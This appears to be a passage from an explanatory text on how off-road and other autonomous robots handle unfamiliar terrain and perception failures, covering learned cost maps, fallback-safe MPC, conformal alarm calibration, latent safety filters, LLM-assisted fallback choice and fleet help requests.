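The penalties that engineers assign to terrain in advance can be too high or too low, so some robots correct them during a drive. SALON records what the ground looked like under each tyre, the vehicle's speed and how rough the ride was. It measures roughness from acceleration and suspension movement, using settings that the researchers tuned to match a passenger's ratings. It uses these records to predict the roughness of the ground ahead and the uncertainty of that prediction, and then applies CVaR.

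The software learns quickly because it starts with features from a large pretrained vision model. After less than a minute of driving, its maps were about as detailed as those of a system trained on far more data. Sivaprakasam and colleagues report that it navigated kilometre-long courses about as well as methods with 100 to 1,000 times as much training data. When the memory is full, the software deletes a record of the most common kind of terrain and speed instead of the oldest record, so a long drive on grass doesn't erase what it learned about gravel.

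A robot can learn that gravel is rough by driving on it, but it can't safely learn about trees by hitting them. The researchers had a person click on one tree in an image, and the software permanently stored its features with a high roughness. That one click was enough to give other trees a high cost. SALON treats stranger objects as dangerous because they are unfamiliar. It groups features from earlier images into clusters and marks a map cell as lethal if its features are too far from every cluster. In one example, the cost map picked out a shattered television hidden in bushes.

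The distance threshold therefore determines which terrain the vehicle can learn about. The vehicle never drives on terrain beyond the threshold, so it can't discover that some of it is harmless. Terrain within the threshold gets a predicted roughness, and the vehicle may drive on it. Crusted lava that resembles dirt would fall within the threshold, and the vehicle would learn the correct cost too late.

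SALON can make some first contacts with unfamiliar terrain gentler. It sets a speed limit for each cell, raising it gradually while the ride's roughness stays below the user's maximum and lowering it when the ride is too rough. This works for hazards, such as bumps, that cause mild but detectable roughness at low speed.

*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Alavilli, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies online learning in a driving simulator. The planner gets its terrain costs from a value function, which estimates how much future reward the vehicle's controller will earn from a given position. One version updates the value function every ten control steps. On one route, the version without updates damaged the vehicle at a spot that the updating version avoided, even though it had not been there before. Presumably it had learned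 from similar but milder ground earlier in the drive.

Across 64 test routes, updating reduced the number of times the vehicle tilted too far forwards or backwards from 12 to 5. However, three of the five were in the most severe category, compared with none of the 12. The test routes were new, but they crossed the same simulated region as the training routes. The planner used only the shape of the ground, so the experiment couldn't test unfamiliar materials.

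### Detours, stalls and tall grass

Assigning higher costs to uncertain ground slows a robot even when the method works. In the snow trial, TravSUITE's average speed was about 6% lower with CVaR than with mean costs. In Viswanath and colleagues' trial, the robot drove 220 metres on a 195-metre route, partly because it went around lightly wooded strips that a person would have driven through. The researchers found the map too cautious along drainage edges and where grass meets brush, which they attribute to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable ground.

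If the terrain cost is high enough, the robot may stop altogether. Suppose it is on the road, and the ten-cell patch from the earlier example lies between it and the goal with no way around. It plans ten steps of one cell each, and the formula adds 4 for every cell of distance left. Waiting on the road costs 3 per step, or 30 in total. Crossing the patch at 5.5 per cell costs 55 but saves 40 in distance, for a net cost of 15, so the robot crosses. At 9 per cell, the net cost is 90 − 40 = 50, so it waits.

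The robot should wait if the patch is lava but not if it is harmless mud, and the planner must decide using only the networks' costs. Banning unfamiliar terrain would keep the robot off the patch in both cases. A finite cost lets it cross when the alternatives are worse, which could destroy the robot if the patch is lava.

Cai and colleagues saw such stalls in their experiments. Their planner had more trouble finding a route when they treated unfamiliar terrain as having zero traction than when they added a penalty. In trials of planning under uncertain traction, mild caution worked best, with traction averaged over the worst 80% of values for a small car and the worst 90% for Spot. In simulations, averaging over a much smaller share made the planner predict so little movement that it got stuck more often. A simpler planner with a large penalty on grass and bushes also got stuck outdoors,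 because these covered most of the test area.

Tall grass often makes off-road robots unnecessarily cautious. Software that uses only the shape of the ground can't distinguish it from a solid obstacle, and *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) notes that such software may give tall grass about the same cost as rocks. Data on how the ground affects a vehicle could correct this, but it exists only where a vehicle has driven. If the initial cost keeps the robot out of tall grass, the robot never collects the data that would lower the cost.

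## What should a robot do once it knows its perception cannot be trusted?

When Rob's detector raises an alarm, he still has to choose an action. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same is true of any robot whose monitor reports that a learned component is working with unfamiliar data. Stopping is an action too, and it can be the wrong one. Another driver may hit a car that stops on a fast road, the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut blocked streets, and a drone that switches off its motors falls.

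A fallback is a safer, simpler behaviour that a robot switches to when it can't rely on one of its components. A drone's fallback might be to land, but if its camera software has just failed, it could land on a busy road. Engineers therefore have to ensure in advance that the robot will still have a safe fallback available when a component fails.

### A second plan at every step

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build a fallback into model predictive control (MPC), a method in which the robot makes a short plan, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Each time, their software makes both a normal plan and a fallback plan. The normal plan uses the perception module's estimates. The fallback plan can use only sensors that keep working when the module fails, such as those that measure a drone's tilt and speed.

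The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the perception module. A drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set, because it no longer needs to detect obstacles. A car parked off the road would also qualify, but not one stopped in a traffic lane.

At each step, the process is as follows:

1. The software estimates the robot's state and checks for an alarm.
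2. If there is no alarm, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action.
3. It accepts only a fallback plan that avoids every unsafe state and reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The plan must work for any disturbance within known limits, such as a gust of wind, and any perception error within a chosen bound.
4. The robot carries out the shared first action, and the software stores the rest of the fallback plan.
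5. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot follows the stored plan to the recovery set and stays there.

The two plans share a first action because the robot will already have taken one step by the time an alarm sounds. That step is also the first step of the fallback plan, so the robot can continue with the rest of it. The software made the fallback plan before the alarm, so it doesn't depend on the bad estimate.

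In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It kept the landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a path that would let it land on the far side. Another planner computed a fallback only after the camera had failed, and its drone came down on the road.

The error bound determines how cautious the robot is. With a wider bound, the normal plan leaves more room for mistakes, and the robot switches to its fallback less often.

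### Calibrating the alarm on recorded faults

The robot is guaranteed to stay safe only if the alarm sounds by the first step at which the perception error exceeds the bound. To calibrate the alarm, Sinha and colleagues record trial runs in which they know the robot's true state. From each run with a fault, they keep only the novelty score at the first faulty step, because consecutive frames are correlated while separate runs are independent.

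With 99 such scores and an accepted risk of 5%, the alarm sounds whenever a new score equals or exceeds the fourth-lowest of the 99. If the next fault arises under the same conditions, the monitor has a 4% chance of missing it, by the ranking argument behind the conformal method described earlier.

The earlier version of the alarm used familiar images and limited false alarms, while this one limits missed faults, which matters more for safety. It needs at least 20 recorded faults to keep the risk of missing a fault to 5%. That limit holds even if the novelty score is useless, but the alarm would then sound almost all the time.

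The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The weather could worsen during a run, and the aircraft braked to a stop if the alarm went off. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more, and the rate of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. With an accepted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that braked would have left it if they had kept going.

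The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. If conditions differ, the limit on missed faults rises by the total variation distance between the old and new fault distributions, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap. Alice can't estimate this distance for terrain she has never thought of, and at a distance of 1 the method guarantees nothing. The method therefore suits changes that engineers can anticipate and sample, such as taking a drone to a new country.

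The robot also can't return to normal operation on its own after an alarm. For example, an aircraft that brakes for a passing shower stays on the runway until someone intervenes.

### Scoring imagined futures

Fallback-safe control needs equations for the robot's motion and an exact description of the unsafe states. With those, software can also calculate which states the robot might reach in the next few moments. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues that switches to a safety controller when the robot might reach an unsafe state. But such equations are hard to write for a wobbling tower of wooden blocks seen through a camera.

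A learned safety filter uses a world model instead. This is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action would change it. A classifier then gives every latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure such as a fallen tower. From these margins, the filter learns a value:

V(z) = min [ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)]

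where z′ is the predicted state after action a. The value is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Researchers call this kind of calculation reachability analysis.

Suppose the tower's margin is now 0.6. Pushing a block sideways leads to a state with value −0.3, and pulling it straight out leads to one with value 0.2. The current state's value is the smaller of its margin and the best next value, which is 0.2, so a safe way forward exists. If the robot's usual policy proposes the sideways push, the filter replaces it with the straight pull. If rewards were summed, many good steps could outweigh one collapse, but taking the minimum prevents this.

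The value is also a learned evaluation, so it can be as wrong on unfamiliar states as Rob's reward is on lava. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a certain region. The world model had no training data from inside that region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the simulated car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere, so the filter had no basis for blocking the move.

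### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and uses their disagreement, u, as a measure of unfamiliarity. Much like the mutual information described earlier, u doesn't count randomness that all the networks predict. UNISafe computes u for a state and an action together, because a world model often encodes an unfamiliar situation as a familiar-looking state.

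The researchers set a threshold ε with the conformal method. For a robot arm playing Jenga, they took 30 held-out runs and found the 90th percentile of the disagreement scores in each. They set ε to the 28th-lowest of these 30 values. As before, a threshold set on familiar data limits only false alarms.

The new safety margin is

min [ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)]

where κ is a positive constant. If ε is 0.5, u is 0.8 and κ is 1, the margin is at most −0.3, even if the classifier rates the state as perfectly safe. The filter then computes values from the new margins. A state gets a negative value if every course of action from it leads to a failure or to somewhere unfamiliar, so the filter can turn the robot back while it is still on familiar ground.

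In one simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither in time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it replaced more than a third of the policy's actions and left more attempts unfinished.

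Seo and colleagues ran the Jenga test on a real Franka arm, with a world model trained on 720 runs, only 90 of which showed failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe active and in 82% with a filter that accounted only for the recorded kinds of failure. Replays can show whether the filter prevents a collapse but not whether the robot could still have finished the game.

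UNISafe's advantage was largest when training examples of failure were scarce. In the car simulations, the researchers measured each filter's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states it classified correctly. With no failures in the training data, UNISafe scored 0.84, while the filter for known failures scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Once the data included 500 random drives, many of which ended in failure, both scored 0.97.

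### When the networks agree and are wrong

UNISafe relies on disagreement between networks, so it can miss an error that they all share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement scores stayed below the threshold throughout the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

At each step, their filter measures the world model's error by comparing the latent state it predicted with the one computed from the next camera image. The filter sets a radius from the recent errors, then uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. As they get worse, the radius grows and the filter uses the lowest safety value from a wider range of states.

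The radius is a percentile of past errors, and the filter adjusts the percentile as it goes. With α as the target share of errors that exceed the radius, the update is

new α_t = α_t + λ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. The filter therefore starts at the 80th percentile. One miss moves it to the 84th, and each step without a miss lowers it by one. A cap on the radius keeps the search close to the prediction, which makes the filter less likely to consider latent states that correspond to nothing real.

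In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a real Franka arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded runs, some of which ended with the tomato on the floor. When the world model received images about two-thirds of a second late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier filter. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both the new filter and UNISafe rescued many runs.

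The comparison in simulation was less one-sided. A robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, while the researchers altered the world model's timing or delayed its images. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changes, but it often treated ordinary movements as unfamiliar, so the robot stalled. The new filter had somewhat more failures than UNISafe but the highest success rate.

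The new filter's main weakness is that it reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. It is suited to faults that build up, such as wheels beginning to slip. It would probably fail on crusted lava, because a world model that mistakes the lava for dirt could predict the next camera image quite accurately until the wheels broke through.

### Asking a larger model what to do

A safety filter makes small corrections to the robot's movement, but some situations require a different goal. If a drone finds burning debris on its landing pad, it needs to land somewhere else. A large language model (LLM) can often suggest a sensible alternative, but it may take too long.

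*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a fast check and a slower decision. In the fast check, a small language model turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the software finds the most similar list from the robot's past normal experience. If even that match is poor, the observation counts as an anomaly. The check ran 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a robot. This was 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies that a GPT-4 query took about 18 seconds, although current models may be faster.

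When AESOP's fast check finds an anomaly, an LLM reads a description of the scene and either lets the robot continue or picks one of several prepared fallbacks. AESOP extends fallback-safe control to cover the LLM's response time. Its planner keeps every fallback within reach for the longest time the response might take, and it keeps the original route open in case the anomaly turns out to be harmless.

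A slow answer makes this hard. At 5 metres per second, a drone would fly 90 metres in 18 seconds and could easily pass the last point from which it can reach one of its landing sites. It may have to slow down or hover while it waits, which uses battery power.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the delay from slow model queries by running them in advance. During normal flight, it uses a vision-language model to mark places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". Each query can take several seconds, but FORTRESS stores the locations for use when an alarm sounds.

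A reasoning model also lists general dangers in advance, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When the robot needs a fallback, a faster embedding model compares descriptions of nearby objects with each danger. The software marks a place as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all the descriptions from past safe operation were. It can accept "person" and "ladder" separately but reject "person on a ladder", even without a record of such an accident. A planner then looks for a path that avoids the marked places and leads to a stored location.

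Ganai and colleagues tested how well this approach separates safe descriptions from unsafe ones. The table gives balanced accuracy on two synthetic datasets and on data from a four-legged robot exploring a room under construction.

| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stored dangers, Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Ten stored dangers, Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
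| Ten stored dangers, OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini at the time | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini at the time | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The fast method scored best on each dataset, but with a different embedding model each time. An engineer has to choose the model before knowing which will work, and the wrong choice would have lowered accuracy on the robot's data from 0.90 to 0.66. Even the best version missed 18% of the robot's unsafe descriptions. The reasoning model o4-mini missed none but rejected 30% of the safe ones.

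### Unfamiliar to one model but not another

Scenes that are unfamiliar to Alice's classifier may be familiar to a larger model trained on much of the internet. Its training data includes descriptions of lava, for example, so it would identify lava as something a robot should stay out of. Using such a model reduces the number of new scenes, but some will remain, and the larger model may be wrong about them because it is also a learned component.

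The larger model can also fail if its input is wrong. In AESOP, the LLM works from a text description written by a vision-language model. If the description calls crusted lava "a dirt path", the LLM will reason about a dirt path, and its knowledge of volcanoes will not help. FORTRESS relies on an object detector for its descriptions and could fail in the same way. Its vision-language model also sometimes suggested landing places close to people or cars, which is one reason the software checks the stored locations for danger before using them.

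AESOP's design can limit the harm from a bad answer because its LLM can only choose from fallbacks that engineers have prepared. Picking the second-best landing field usually does little harm. The dangerous mistake is continuing when the anomaly is serious, and no choice of landing fields protects against that. Engineers could require stronger evidence for continuing than for falling back, but this would mean more unnecessary landings.

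### When many robots ask for help

If the software has no safe response, it can ask a person for help. Seo and colleagues describe an extra rule for UNISafe that halts the robot if even its safest action leads to high disagreement. They say the robot should then ask for human help. In their Jenga test, the arm kept working when a block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

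Asking people for help takes up a lot of their time if most of the alarms are false. In the earlier example, Rob's detector produced 90 runs of false alarms an hour. If a person needed two minutes to deal with each run, Rob alone would need three people working full time.

Even with few false alarms, a fleet can overwhelm its helpers. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. That is 100 requests an hour, or a little over three people's work. Suppose the company employs ten people, three times as many as it normally needs. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 500 cars ask at once, those ten people need 100 minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits about 50 minutes. Clearing the queue in five minutes would take 200 people.

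Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because cars with the same software need help in the same situations, so their requests tend to arrive together. Waymo's backlog formed this way during the power cut. One person could answer many identical requests at once, which would shorten the queue, but a mistake would then affect all of those cars.

The fallback therefore has to be somewhere the robot can wait for an answer, however long the queue. A car can wait an hour with little harm off the road, but not in the middle of a junction.

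### Learning from the event

Once the robot is safe, its engineers can improve the perception module if the robot saved the right data. Sinha and colleagues note in their 2022 overview that fleets produce more data than anyone can store or label. Saving data only after an accident isn't enough, because accidents are rare even when the learned components often make errors. A common approach is to save the inputs on which the model is least certain. But this would miss crusted lava that the classifier confidently labels as dirt, so the robot should also save data from moments when its sensors disagreed, its predictions failed or a person took over.

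Adding the new images to the training set may not help much either. If Alice adds 20 pictures of lava to 40,000 others, they make up 0.05% of the training data, and a network can get a low average error while ignoring them. Sinha and colleagues suggest training the network to perform well in each kind of situation instead of on average. Alice must also give lava a reward. Retraining changes the network's outputs, so she must set the detector's threshold again too.

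Retraining takes time. Restricting where the robot may operate can protect it in the meantime, as Waymo's flood restrictions were meant to do. A robot can also restrict its own behaviour. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. This keeps its learned components on familiar inputs and reduces the need for fallbacks.

Lifting a restriction can expose the robot to unfamiliar inputs. If a drone has collected all its data while flying slowly, its model of how other aircraft respond may be wrong once it flies fast, even over the same city. Engineers can reduce this risk by relaxing the restriction in small steps and collecting data at each step.
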